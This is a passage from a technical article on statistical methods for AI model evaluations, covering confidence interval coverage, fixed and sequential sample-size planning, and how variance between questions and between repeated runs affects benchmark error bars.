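| 95% | 87.7% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 99% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 98.2% |
| 99.83% | 15.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 98.7% |

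The Wald interval works reasonably well when the success rate is near 50% but badly when it is near 0% or 100%. For example, a model with a true success rate of 99% has a 37% chance of passing all 100 trials, and when it does, the interval shrinks to the single point 100% and excludes the true rate.

Wilson's low coverage in the last row has a different cause. The true failure rate is 0.17%, but after one failure in 100 trials the Wilson interval for the failure rate starts at 0.177%. The interval therefore excludes the true rate in every test with at least one failure, which is about 16% of tests. For 20 trials, Schilling and Doi's *A Coverage Probability Approach to Finding an Optimal Binomial Confidence Procedure* reports that the 95% Wilson interval has a minimum coverage of 83.66%, at a failure rate just under 0.89%.

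Running more trials moves this weak spot closer to a failure rate of zero but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 trials, it lies at about 0.018%, and coverage there is still only about 84%. Thulin's higher minimum coverage for large samples applies only to success rates from 1% to 99%, so it excludes this weak spot.

Clopper–Pearson has the opposite fault of missing the true success rate less often than the evaluator allows. If the true rate is 99%, a perfect run is quite likely, so even a perfect run gives an interval that contains 99%, and the 2.5% allowed for misses caused by too few failures goes unused. Three or more failures have a probability of 7.9%, which is above the 2.5% allowed for misses caused by too many, and four or more have a probability of 1.8%. The interval therefore misses only at four or more failures, and the total chance of a miss is 1.8%, when the evaluator was willing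 to accept 5%.

### Choosing the number of trials by interval width

For planning by interval width, Thulin approximates the average length of the Clopper–Pearson interval as

2z · √(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/n

The first term is the usual normal-approximation length. The second is the extra length that comes with the guarantee, since the Wilson interval is shorter by about 1/n on average, whatever the success rate and confidence level.

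An interval that extends ε on each side has length 2ε, and each further trial shortens it by about ε/n. Removing an excess length of 1/n therefore takes about 1/ε more trials, which is 20 for a half-width of 5 percentage points and 100 for a half-width of 1 point.

Direct calculations agree. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, computed the sample sizes that give each interval a chosen average length. For an average half-width of 5 percentage points at a success rate of 40%, the Wilson interval needs 365 trials and the Clopper–Pearson interval needs 386. For 1 percentage point at a success rate of 20%, they need 6,144 and 6,245.

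Setting Thulin's expression equal to a target length d and solving for n gives

n = [2z²p(1 − p) + 2z · √(z²p²(1 − p)² + d · p(1 − p)) + d] / d²

rounded up. Here d is the full length, 2ε. With p = 1/2, which requires the most trials, the formula compares with the earlier ones as follows at 95% confidence:

| Half-width or margin | Normal formula | Exact minimum | Clopper–Pearson, by Thulin's formula | Hoeffding formula |
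|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 101 | 106 | 185 |
| 5 points | 385 | 391 | 404 | 738 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 9,651 | 9,704 | 18,445 |

Thulin's formula slightly overestimates the number of trials needed. For a half-width of 1 percentage point, it gives 9,704, while Budde and colleagues calculated 9,701. They rely on the result that the interval is widest when half the trials succeed, so with 9,701 trials it is at most 2 percentage points wide, however many succeed.

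Chen's exact minimum of 9,651 trials is the number needed to report the observed rate plus or minus 1 point. Limiting the width of a Clopper–Pearson interval instead takes slightly more trials, because that method limits the chance of missing the true rate to 2.5% on each side, while Chen's requirement limits only the total chance.

The Clopper–Pearson interval gets narrower when successes or failures are rare. If 1% of 9,701 trials succeed, it extends only about 0.2 percentage points on each side, while the fixed margin is still 1 point, as large as the observed rate.

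When about half of 391 trials succeed, the fixed margin is instead narrower, at 5 points on each side compared with about 5.1 for the Clopper–Pearson interval. Either interval is valid if the evaluator chose it before the test. Picking the narrower one after seeing the count is not safe, because the combined procedure can miss the true success rate more often than either method alone. Running trials until the interval looks narrow enough is also unsafe, because it changes the coverage.

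Assuming p = 1/2 is often too cautious, so Thulin also offers a version that averages the interval's length over a prior for p. With a uniform prior, a half-width of 5 points takes 257 trials instead of 404. The interval still has at least 95% coverage, but it may be wider than planned. If the model succeeds about half the time, the interval will extend about 6.3 points on each side.

### Wilson or Clopper–Pearson

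Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. Budde and colleagues classify Wilson as unsound and recommend Clopper–Pearson. The two groups disagree about whether an interval's coverage has to reach the stated confidence level on average or at every success rate, though neither disputes the other's coverage figures.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, the 2026 paper on the evalstats package, simulated pass/fail tests with up to 100 items at 12 success rates from 2% to 98%. It ran 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of success rate and number of items.

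| 95% interval | Mean coverage | Coverage in the worst combination | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 points |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |

The paper then tested both intervals on small samples drawn from real benchmark results, taking the model's score on the full benchmark as its true success rate. The Wilson interval contained the true rate 95.8% of the time and the Clopper–Pearson interval 97.5% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval was again about a tenth wider.

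On this evidence the paper makes Wilson its default, though its own figures make the choice look fairly close. It also scores intervals by their width plus a penalty for each miss, proportional to the size of the miss. Clopper–Pearson's score is less than 2% worse than Wilson's in the simulations and 3% worse on the real data, because it misses less often, which makes up for most of its extra width.

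The worst combination in the table is also not the worst case, because a simulation at 12 success rates misses dips in coverage between or beyond them, such as the Wilson interval's drop to 83.66% with 20 trials. For the Bayesian interval, ten trials at a failure rate of 2% are enough to produce coverage as low as the table's figure. A single failure gives an interval that starts at 2.3%, so the interval contains the true rate only when there are no failures, which happens in 82% of tests.

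Schilling and Doi suggest that the choice of method should depend on how the evaluator will use the intervals. An organisation that computes many intervals can accept approximate coverage, since about the right share of them will contain the true success rate. Someone who needs a single interval may prefer guaranteed coverage.

The first kind of use includes a leaderboard that tracks dozens of models, where no major decision depends on any single interval and readers benefit from narrower ones. Wilson seems the better choice here, but its average coverage of about 95% applies when success rates are spread widely between 0 and 1. On a 100-question benchmark where nearly every model scores around 99%, its coverage is 92%.

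A safety claim about one model, however, concerns a single success rate, and good coverage at other rates doesn't make up for poor coverage at that one. Width is also a much weaker objection when the evaluator can choose the number of trials, since 20 extra trials are enough to get the guarantee at a half-width of 5 points. It is a stronger objection when the test has only 15 or 20 questions and writing more would be expensive.

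The Wilson interval's coverage falls furthest below 95% when its lower limit for a rare event is too high. After one harmful response in 1,000 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate of harmful responses is 0.018% to 0.56%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.003% to 0.56%. The upper limits are nearly the same, so either method works for a developer who claims only that harmful responses are rare. But Wilson's lower limit can be too high to support an evaluator's claim that an attack works at least a certain share of the time.

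Even the Wilson upper limit can be too low. Under the Wilson formula, 268 trials without a failure are enough to claim a failure rate below 1% at one-sided 95% confidence, but the exact calculation requires 299. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 6.8% chance of passing all 268 trials, which is more than the 5% allowed. Budde and colleagues therefore have the better argument when a claim has to hold at the model's actual failure rate.

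Schilling and Doi propose that anyone who reports an approximate interval should label it as approximate and give its minimum coverage. Someone who reports an exact interval could give its average coverage alongside the stated level, so readers can see how cautious it is. Either figure would be more useful than an unlabelled error bar, which could come from any of the four formulas.

### Shorter exact intervals

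Other exact methods can give shorter intervals than Clopper–Pearson and still guarantee coverage. They limit the total chance of a miss to 5%, whereas Clopper–Pearson also limits the chance on each side to 2.5%. For each success rate p, these methods choose the shortest run of counts whose total probability is at least 95%. The interval for an observed count k then contains every p whose run includes k. For 18 successes in 20, the upper limit falls from 98.8% to 98.2%.

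One of these methods, Theodore Sterne's from 1954, selects the most probable counts first, and its intervals sometimes have gaps. After no successes in 20 trials, his 90% interval includes 0 to 12.7% and 14.1% to 14.7%, but not the values in between. Schilling and Doi checked every sample size up to 100 at three confidence levels and found gaps in about 40% of the 300 cases.

The Blyth–Still–Casella interval has no gaps and has the shortest possible average length. But Thulin points out that its 90% interval need not lie inside its 95% interval for the same data, so lowering the confidence level can add success rates that the 95% interval excluded. Blaker's interval avoids this problem and always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval, but it sometimes has gaps. Thulin considers nested intervals without gaps important enough to stay with Clopper–Pearson. Budde and colleagues also use it,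 partly because the Blyth–Still–Casella method is hard to program and slow to compute.

The defects seem rare in practice. For up to 100 trials, Schilling and Doi found no 90% Blyth–Still–Casella interval that extended outside the 95% interval, and no 95% interval that extended outside the 99% interval. Blaker's intervals were never more than 0.62% longer on average than the shortest possible. Schilling and Doi also devised a version of Sterne's method that removes the holes without adding length, and published its intervals for every sample size up to 100.

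These methods are most useful for a small, expensive test that needs guaranteed coverage, as long as the evaluator chooses the method before seeing the results. They help little in a large test. With 1,000 trials, the Clopper–Pearson interval is only about 0.1 percentage points longer on average than the Wilson interval.

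## Stopping before the planned number

Guaranteeing a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence takes 391 trials because the number has to cover the hardest case, a model that succeeds about half the time. For a success rate of 95%, the variance p(1 − p) is 0.0475 instead of 0.25, and the normal formula gives only 73 trials. The evaluator doesn't know the rate in advance, but a few dozen trials with hardly any failures make it fairly clear that the model isn't near 50%, and running 300 more then looks wasteful.

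In a sequential method, the evaluator uses the results so far to decide whether to run more trials. This can cut the number of trials by more than half for a model that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. With the most obvious stopping rule, however, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Why a narrow interval is not a safe signal to stop

The obvious method is to compute a confidence interval after every trial and stop once it extends no more than 5 percentage points on each side of the estimate. Chow and Robbins analysed this rule in 1965 using the normal approximation, and it is named after them. Taken literally, the rule stops after one trial if it uses the Wald interval, because the interval has zero width whether that trial succeeds or fails.

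The Clopper–Pearson interval doesn't have that defect, and for a fixed number of trials it misses the true rate at most 2.5% of the time on each side. But the Chow–Robbins rule breaks this guarantee too. Suppose the model's true success rate is 89.7% and the evaluator stops as soon as the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is at most 10 points wide. These are the three earliest points at which a mostly successful run can stop:

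| Result when the evaluator stops | Lower limit of the interval | Chance of stopping here |
|---|---|---|
| 36 successes in 36 | 90.3% | 2.0% |
| 53 successes in 54 | 90.1% | 1.2% |
| 66 successes in 68 | 89.8% | 1.0% |

All three intervals lie above the true rate, so the chance of a miss on this side is 4.2%, well above 2.5%. Misses on the other side bring the total to about 6%.

A lucky streak raises the observed rate above the true rate and narrows the interval, because intervals are narrowest near 0% and 100%. An evaluator who stops once the interval is narrow enough therefore tends to stop when the estimate is too high. After an unlucky start the interval is wider, so the evaluator continues and later trials can offset the bad luck. Budde and colleagues computed the coverage of this stopping rule for a margin of 5 points at 90% confidence, and it fell below 90% at some success rates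 with both Wald and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

Even specialists commonly make this mistake. In *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013), Chen and Chen find it in a published method for fixed-width intervals. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues find a version of it in six earlier works on systems that combine choices with chance. The methods in those six works recompute their intervals as data arrive and use the full confidence level each time, which invalidates the proofs.

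Kueffner and colleagues also note that if the width of the intervals shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the observed rate will eventually stray so far from the true rate that the interval excludes it, and this will happen repeatedly. Someone who can stop at any moment, for any reason, could therefore wait for an interval that excludes the true rate and be certain of getting one.

Stopping when the confidence interval reaches a set width does much less damage than stopping when a result becomes significant. For experiments that compare a treatment with a control, Nordin and Schultzberg (2024) prove in *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* that coverage under this rule approaches the stated level as the target width shrinks to zero. They explain that the rule depends only on the variance of the estimate, whereas stopping at significance depends directly on the estimate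 itself.

That reassurance is weaker for a single success rate, because the estimated variance, p̂(1 − p̂), depends entirely on the observed rate. It also guarantees little about coverage at any particular margin. In their journal version, *Exact Group Sequential Methods for Estimating a Binomial Proportion* (2013), Chen and Chen tested a stopping rule whose coverage in theory approaches 95% as the margin shrinks. With a margin of 10 points, its coverage was well below 95% at most success rates.

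Such rules are common in simulation software. Budde and colleagues' survey included eight tools without guaranteed coverage. Six of them stopped when an interval became narrow enough, and one of those six used Clopper–Pearson intervals, as in the example above. The other two used sequential methods by Chen that achieved their stated coverage in tests, but nobody has proved that they do so near p = 1/2.

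### Two stages

The simplest valid method uses a first batch of trials to get a rough range for p and a second batch to estimate it. Budde and colleagues describe the general recipe, which divides the allowed chance of a miss, δ, between the two batches. For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, an evaluator who expects a high success rate could proceed as follows:

1. Split δ = 0.05 into 0.01 for the first batch and 0.04 for the second.
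2. Run 100 trials. Suppose 95 succeed.
3. Compute the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit at 99% confidence, which is 87.4%.
4. Run Chen's exact search over success rates from 87.4% to 100%, with δ = 0.04. The smallest sufficient number is 191 trials, with a worst-case coverage of 96.3%.
5. Run 191 new trials and report their observed rate, plus or minus 5 points.

The result can be wrong only if the lower limit from the first batch was too high (probability at most 1%) or the second batch gives a wrong estimate although the limit was correct (at most 4%), so the total probability of error is at most 5%. This takes 291 trials in total, 100 fewer than the fixed plan.

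The final estimate leaves out the first 100 trials because their results determined the size of the second batch. Pooling the two batches would make the number of trials depend on the data used in the estimate, which was the problem with the Chow–Robbins rule.

The method needs more trials than the fixed plan when the evaluator's expectation is wrong. If only 50 of the first 100 trials succeed, the remaining range includes 1/2, and the second batch needs 431 trials to reach 96% confidence, for a total of 531, which is 140 more than a fixed plan. A smaller first batch would waste fewer trials in this case, but it would give a wider range when the model does well. An evaluator who can't guess whether the rate will be high or low should compute both limits in step 3, with 0.5% for each, which makes the second batch slightly larger.

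### Correcting for repeated looks

A second approach keeps the Chow–Robbins idea but requires more than 95% confidence at each check, so that the overall chance of missing the true success rate stays below 5%. Jesse Frey worked out how much stricter each check has to be. *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* (Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei, 2017) reprints Frey's recommended settings for margins of 10, 5 and 1 points at three confidence levels.

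For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, each look uses a confidence level of 95.67%, for which z is about 2.02. The rule also adds six imaginary successes and six imaginary failures when it estimates the variance. With k successes in n trials, the evaluator computes

p̃ = (k + 6)/(n + 12)

and stops once

p̃(1 − p̃)/n ≤ (0.05/2.02)²

The reported estimate is still the ordinary observed rate, k/n.

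The imaginary results prevent a short lucky streak from ending the test. The earliest possible stop is after 91 successes or 91 failures in a row, compared with 36 for the uncorrected Clopper–Pearson rule. The test ends after about 130 trials if the observed success rate stays near 95%, and it never takes more than 409 trials.

Finding these settings takes a lot of computation. For a given p, a program tracks the probability of every combination of n trials and k successes at which the test is still running. With each new trial, a share p of that probability moves to k + 1 successes and the rest stays at k. Whenever the rule stops the test, the program checks whether the estimate is within the margin. A test of up to 409 trials has about 84,000 combinations, and one with a margin of 1 point has about 47 million. The program must repeat this for many values of p at each candidate confidence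 level.

Budde and colleagues consider the calculation very hard even for tests of 100 to 1,000 trials. This is a serious problem for software that has to accept any margin, but it matters less to an evaluator who wants a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, because someone has already done that calculation.

### Planned batches

Evaluators often run trials in parallel, so checking the results after every one is inconvenient. In Chen and Chen's group-sequential designs, they check only after planned batches. The designs use a family of stopping rules with a single adjustable number, ζ, where a smaller ζ means more trials and higher coverage. A program searches for the largest ζ that keeps coverage at or above 95% at every success rate.

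An evenly spaced grid of success rates could miss the lowest coverage, so Chen and Chen bound the chance of a miss over a whole range of rates from a to b:

P(miss) ≤ P(p̂ ≤ b − ε, if p = a) + P(p̂ ≥ a + ε, if p = b)

Low estimates are most likely when the success rate is at the bottom of the range, and high estimates when it is at the top, so the bound holds for every rate in between. If the bound is above 5%, the program splits the range in two and computes a bound for each half. It accepts the rule once every piece has a bound of 5% or less.

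Their main example has a margin of 5 points, 95% confidence and seven batches. The evaluator stops when

n ≥ 1,609 · [1/4 − (|p̂ − 1/2| − 0.0375)²]

where 1,609 comes from setting ζ to about 2.68. The formula translates into a table that anyone can follow during a test:

| Trials so far | Stop if there are at most this many failures |
|---|---|
| 59 | 0 |
| 116 | 4 |
| 173 | 14 |
| 231 | 31 |
| 288 | 56 |
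| 345 | 94 |
| 403 | Always stop |

The same limits apply to successes when a model nearly always fails. Chen and Chen illustrate the design with a clinical trial in which 52 of the first 288 patients respond to a treatment. The trial stops there, 103 patients short of the 391 a fixed plan would need. At worst, the design needs 403 patients, 12 more than the fixed plan.

The expected number of trials follows from the binomial probabilities of stopping at each stage:

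| True success rate | Expected trials | Compared with 391 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 403 | 3% more |
| 80% | 320 | 18% fewer |
| 90% | 218 | 44% fewer |
| 95% | 154 | 61% fewer |
| 99% | 85 | 78% fewer |

This is a much better tradeoff than the two-stage method, because it uses every trial in the final estimate and a wrong guess about the model adds at most 12 trials. The two-stage method is mainly useful when no published design fits the evaluator's margin and confidence level, since it needs only a Clopper–Pearson limit and one exact search.

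Chen and Chen also compared stopping rules that check the results after every trial, using a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence. A properly adjusted rule based on Clopper–Pearson intervals generally needed fewer trials than rules based on other standard intervals. Their own formula needed even fewer at every success rate.

If a test can stop early, the trials must come in random order. Otherwise, if a benchmark lists its easy questions first, a model may pass the first 59 and the test may end before reaching a hard one. The order wouldn't matter under a fixed plan that runs every question.

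### The fewest trials on average

No stopping rule can have the lowest expected number of trials at every success rate, so Yaacoub and colleagues look for the rule with the lowest average over a prior distribution of success rates. They assign a small penalty, c, to each trial and a penalty of 1 to a miss.

A program works backwards from a distant final trial, comparing the expected loss from stopping with that from continuing for each possible number of trials and successes. The loss from stopping is the probability of a miss, given the results so far. The loss from continuing is c plus the average loss of the two situations that can follow, weighted by the probabilities that the next trial succeeds or fails. The evaluator stops at the first point where the loss from stopping is no greater than the loss from continuing.

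With a uniform prior, a margin of 5 points and a cost of 0.0001 per trial, the best rule never stops before trial 59, whatever the results, and always stops by trial 561. Yaacoub and colleagues were surprised that the rule has a minimum number of trials, and knew of no other optimal sequential rule that does.

This calculation controls only average coverage. Yaacoub and colleagues would have preferred to constrain worst-case coverage, but it is unclear how to find the optimal rule under that constraint. They instead adjusted each method until its worst-case coverage was 95%, then compared the expected numbers of trials.

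At some success rates, the best fixed plan needed almost eight times as many trials as the optimal rule. The optimal rule needed about as many trials as Frey's at most rates, but almost 50% fewer near 0% and 100%. An evaluator who uses the optimal rule should repeat the worst-case check for their own margin, since the optimisation doesn't include that check.

Also, the rule reports the centre of the 10-point interval most likely to contain p, not the observed rate. This centre is never above 95% or below 5%, so the reported result after a perfect run would be 95% plus or minus 5 points. The interval is good, but its centre is a biased estimate of the success rate of a model that never fails, and a leaderboard that printed only the centre would mislead its readers.

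### Intervals that hold at every look

All the methods so far require the evaluator to choose the margin and the stopping rule in advance. A confidence sequence removes this requirement. It is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain p. The evaluator can check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason, including running out of budget or getting a result that already seems clear.

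The crudest way to build one is to divide the allowed 5% among all the looks, which wastes trials because it ignores the fact that successive intervals share most of their data. Kueffner and colleagues use constructions that take account of the overlap, including test martingales, which work like the winnings in a fair game. A simple example compares two probabilities of the observed count, k successes in n trials. If all success rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible, every count from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). If the success rate is p, the probability is the binomial P(k). Their ratio is

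M = 1 / [(n + 1) · P(k)]

If p is the true rate, M behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets, so its average stays at 1 however many trials are run. The chance that M ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, by Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for such games. The interval after n trials therefore consists of every p for which P(k) is greater than δ/(n + 1), and the chance that at least one interval in the series excludes the true rate is at most δ.

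A confidence sequence is wider than a single Clopper–Pearson interval for the same number of trials. At 95% confidence, it takes 69 successes in a row to narrow to 10 percentage points, compared with 36 for Clopper–Pearson. If the observed rate is 95%, it takes about 250 trials, which is still fewer than the fixed number of 391. If the observed rate is 50%, it takes about 1,270, more than three times the fixed number. For a test with a known margin, a group-sequential design clearly needs fewer trials. The confidence sequence is better for continuous monitoring, where nobody knows in advance how long the test will run or who will look at the results.

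Kueffner and colleagues report that their software needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best. That figure doesn't carry over to estimating a single success rate, because their systems involve many unknown probabilities. The gain also comes from a better choice of what to sample and from a test that avoids estimating the probabilities.

### When only a threshold matters

Some evaluators need to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model's failure rate is below 1%, rather than estimate the rate. Budde and colleagues describe Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test as an efficient method for such questions. The test compares how probable the results are under two candidate rates.

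With a failure-rate limit of 1% and a hoped-for rate of 0.1%, each trial without a failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by 10. The evaluator may claim a failure rate below 1% once the ratio reaches 20. If the true rate is 1% or more, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5% by Ville's inequality, no matter how long the test runs.

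With no failures, the ratio reaches 20 after 332 trials, compared with 299 for the fixed zero-failure test. But the evaluator can continue after a failure, and the ratio will reach 20 at trial 587 if there are no more failures. Extending the fixed test after a failure would break its 5% limit, but this method allows for the extra trials, so the limit still holds. A full version of Wald's test also has a lower boundary at which the evaluator stops, so that a test of a bad model doesn't run indefinitely.

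The observed rate at the end of such a test is a poor estimate of the failure rate. The test ends in a pass only when failures have been rare enough, so models that pass tend to look better than they are. Nordin and Schultzberg give this bias as a reason to stop when the estimate is precise enough, rather than when the test reaches a verdict, if the size of an effect matters. An evaluator who wants to publish a failure rate as well as a verdict should report a confidence sequence or run a separate batch of trials for the estimate.

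## When questions are related or the benchmark is fixed

All the sample sizes so far assume independent trials that share one success rate. In real benchmarks, some questions are much harder than others, evaluators often run each question several times, and groups of questions may come from the same text or template. In these cases, 391 trials may be more than needed for a margin of 5 points, or far too few, depending on which success rate the evaluator wants to know.

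### Which success rate to estimate

NIST distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that an evaluator might estimate. The fixed benchmark target is accuracy on the particular questions in the benchmark, and the task population target is accuracy on the wider class of tasks they represent. A researcher comparing two models on a published test may care only about that test. A company that wants to know how often a model will fix its customers' bugs needs the task population target, because the customers will bring new bugs.

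An estimated success rate is more uncertain for the task population than for a fixed benchmark. Repeating an evaluation of a fixed benchmark would reuse the same questions, so only the outcomes of individual runs would change. Repeating it for the population would also involve drawing new questions, which might be easier or harder. NIST points out that two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the usual standard error gave intervals that were valid for the population but much too wide for the benchmark itself.

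### Why unequal questions don't require more trials

Suppose a benchmark has n questions with success rates p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and the model answers each one once. The number of successes no longer follows a binomial distribution, but its average is still np̄, where p̄ is the mean of the rates. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give its variance as

np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

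The first term is the binomial variance. The second is the sum of the squared differences between each question's rate and the mean, so unequal rates always reduce the variance. If the model always passes half the questions and never passes the others, the variance is zero and every evaluation gives exactly 50%.

Coverage depends on the whole distribution, so a smaller variance alone doesn't guarantee higher coverage. Hoeffding (1956) proved the stronger result needed here in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*. Let b and c be whole numbers with b ≤ np̄ ≤ c. Among all sets of rates with mean p̄, the probability that the number of successes lies between b and c, inclusive, is lowest when all the rates are equal.

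For example, suppose a model answers two questions, each with a success rate of 0.5. It gets exactly one right half the time. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is the same, but the model gets exactly one right 82% of the time. Moving the rates apart without changing their mean makes extreme results less likely and middle results more likely. In the earlier example of ten trials with a margin of 15 points, coverage at a success rate of 0.5 was 65.6%. With five questions at 0.9 and five at 0.1, it is 89.8%.

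Chen's acceptable counts meet Hoeffding's condition whenever nε is at least 1, that is, when the margin is at least one success wide. For 391 trials and a margin of 5 points, nε is 19.55. An evaluator who runs each of 391 questions once can therefore still be more than 95% confident of being within 5 points of the model's average rate on those questions, however much they vary in difficulty. Running 79 questions five times each also works, because the resulting 395 independent trials are also sufficient. Every question must get the same number of runs, or questions with more runs will count for more in the observed rate.

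The zero-failure test also works when failure rates differ between prompts. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If p̄ is the average failure rate, this is never more than (1 − p̄)ⁿ, because a geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary mean. So 299 different prompts without a failure still support an average failure rate below 1% on those prompts.

The runs must still be independent. On a fixed benchmark, several questions can share a difficult passage without violating this, because the passage affects each question's success rate but doesn't make one run's outcome depend on another's. Runs would not be independent if the provider stored an earlier answer and returned it again.

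### How far the binomial number overshoots

Binomial intervals are valid for a fixed benchmark but wider than necessary, because they count differences between questions as random variation. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) analyses this excess width and cites a measurement of it from *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

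Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. They pooled the 495 runs for each model and prompt and computed a Wilson interval, treating the runs as independent trials with one success rate. In the median case, this interval was 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set of problems and 2.05 times too narrow for new problems of the same kind.

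Both errors arise because models usually pass or fail a given problem consistently. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same outcome on all five runs. In the median case, differences between problems accounted for 74% of the variance in pass/fail outcomes, and luck between runs of the same problem accounted for the other 26% or so. For a fixed benchmark, only that 26% contributes to the uncertainty. By the normal approximation, about 100 runs would then be enough instead of 391, provided that every question gets the same number of runs.

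An evaluator can't count on this saving in advance, since another model might be much less consistent. Running each question once doesn't show how consistent the model is either, because a question it passed might have a success rate of 100% or 50%.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, run every task once and use the remaining runs to repeat randomly chosen tasks a second time. Their interval is narrower when the two runs of a task disagree less often. They tested the design on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, with 880 tasks run five times each. They estimated the average of all 4,400 outcomes from 1,100 of them, comparing one run of each task plus 220 repeats with 1,100 runs chosen at random.

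The new design gave narrower 95% intervals in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The mean squared error of the estimates fell even more, by a median of 87%, because random selection includes some tasks several times and misses others altogether.

The advantage depends on having enough repeats and consistent outcomes. With only 15 repeats, the intervals were narrower in 9 of the 16 configurations. In tests that allowed an AI agent up to two attempts per run, they were narrower in only 6 of 144 conditions. The design seems a good default for single-answer coding tasks, but Cheng and colleagues' results are evidence against using it everywhere.

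Ye constructs intervals for other quantities on a fixed benchmark, such as the share of questions that a model solves at least half the time. These intervals have guaranteed coverage for every possible set of success rates. In simulations, the usual bootstrap fell short of its stated coverage in 41 of 135 settings, while the guaranteed methods never did. The data can give a useful lower limit on the share of questions that a model could ever solve, but no method can give a useful upper limit, because a question that the model failed every time may still have a small positive success rate.

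### Testing part of a benchmark

An evaluator who cannot run the whole benchmark can draw questions at random. If the same question can be drawn more than once, every trial succeeds with probability p̄, and the binomial numbers apply unchanged. Drawing without replacement is more efficient because no trial repeats a question.

Chen (2007), in *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimating Proportion of Finite Population*, gives the exact calculation when each question has a fixed outcome. Suppose the benchmark has N questions and the model would answer M of them correctly, every time. The probability of k successes among n questions is then

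C(M, k) · C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n)

This is the number of samples with k successes divided by the number of possible samples. The requirement is the same as before, with M/N in place of p. M could be any whole number from 0 to N. Chen proves that coverage is lowest either at an end of the range or at a value of M equal to N(k/n − ε) rounded down or N(k/n + ε) rounded up, for some whole number k. With no prior knowledge of M, finding the lowest coverage takes at most n + 2 checks, however large the benchmark is.

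For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, the smallest sufficient numbers are:

| Questions in the benchmark | Questions to test |
|---|---|
| 500 | 221 |
| 1,000 | 281 |
| 2,000 | 331 |
| 10,000 | 381 |
| Unlimited | 391 |

The reduction in trials is large when the sample covers a substantial part of the benchmark, but it is only ten trials for a benchmark of 10,000 questions. If the evaluator tests every question and each question always gives the same outcome, there is no sampling error.

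When outcomes vary from run to run, as they usually do, this calculation applies to the score that one complete pass through the benchmark would produce, not to the model's average over many passes. It fits best when the outcomes already exist and the main expense is checking them. For example, a team with 1,000 stored transcripts could have experts grade a random 281 to estimate the success rate across all 1,000.

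### New questions or more runs

When the goal is to estimate the success rate across a population of tasks, 391 trials are enough if each uses a new question drawn independently from that population, because the binomial formula still holds. The calculation is no longer valid if the evaluator reaches 391 trials by repeating a smaller set of questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variance. With N questions and R runs of each, the variance of the observed rate is

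(V_between + V_within/R) / N

V_between is the variance of the success rate across questions, and V_within is the average variance between runs of the same question. Running each question more times reduces only V_within/R, while adding questions reduces both terms.

In Miller's example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. Running each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it in half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

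Repeats helped even less in Zhou and colleagues' data, where most of the variance was between problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the least consistent one. The table below applies their median split of the variance to a model that succeeds half the time. The margins are for 95% confidence and use the normal approximation.

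| Questions × runs | Margin for the fixed benchmark | Margin for the task population |
|---|---|---|
| 395 × 1 | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 79 × 5 | 2.5 points | 9.8 points |
| 79 × 1,000 | 0.2 points | 9.5 points |

With 79 questions, no number of repeats brings the population margin of error close to 5 points. An evaluator who pools 79,000 runs could report a margin of a fraction of a point for a population estimate that may be off by nine points.

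Repeats can still be worth buying when new questions are expensive. If a new question costs c_q and one run costs c_r, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise use of a fixed budget is

R = √((V_within/V_between) · (c_q/c_r))

For their benchmark, repeating runs becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much. They also recommend two or three runs per problem in a pilot, because one isn't enough to separate the two kinds of variance. All these figures are for a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably make repeats more useful.

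Lowering the temperature to avoid run-to-run variance doesn't help. Miller considers true/false questions whose success rates are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses its more likely answer, so every rate above 1/2 becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0. V_within falls to 0, but V_between triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for a single run stays the same, and repeats can no longer reduce any of it. Lowering the temperature can also change the model's average success rate.

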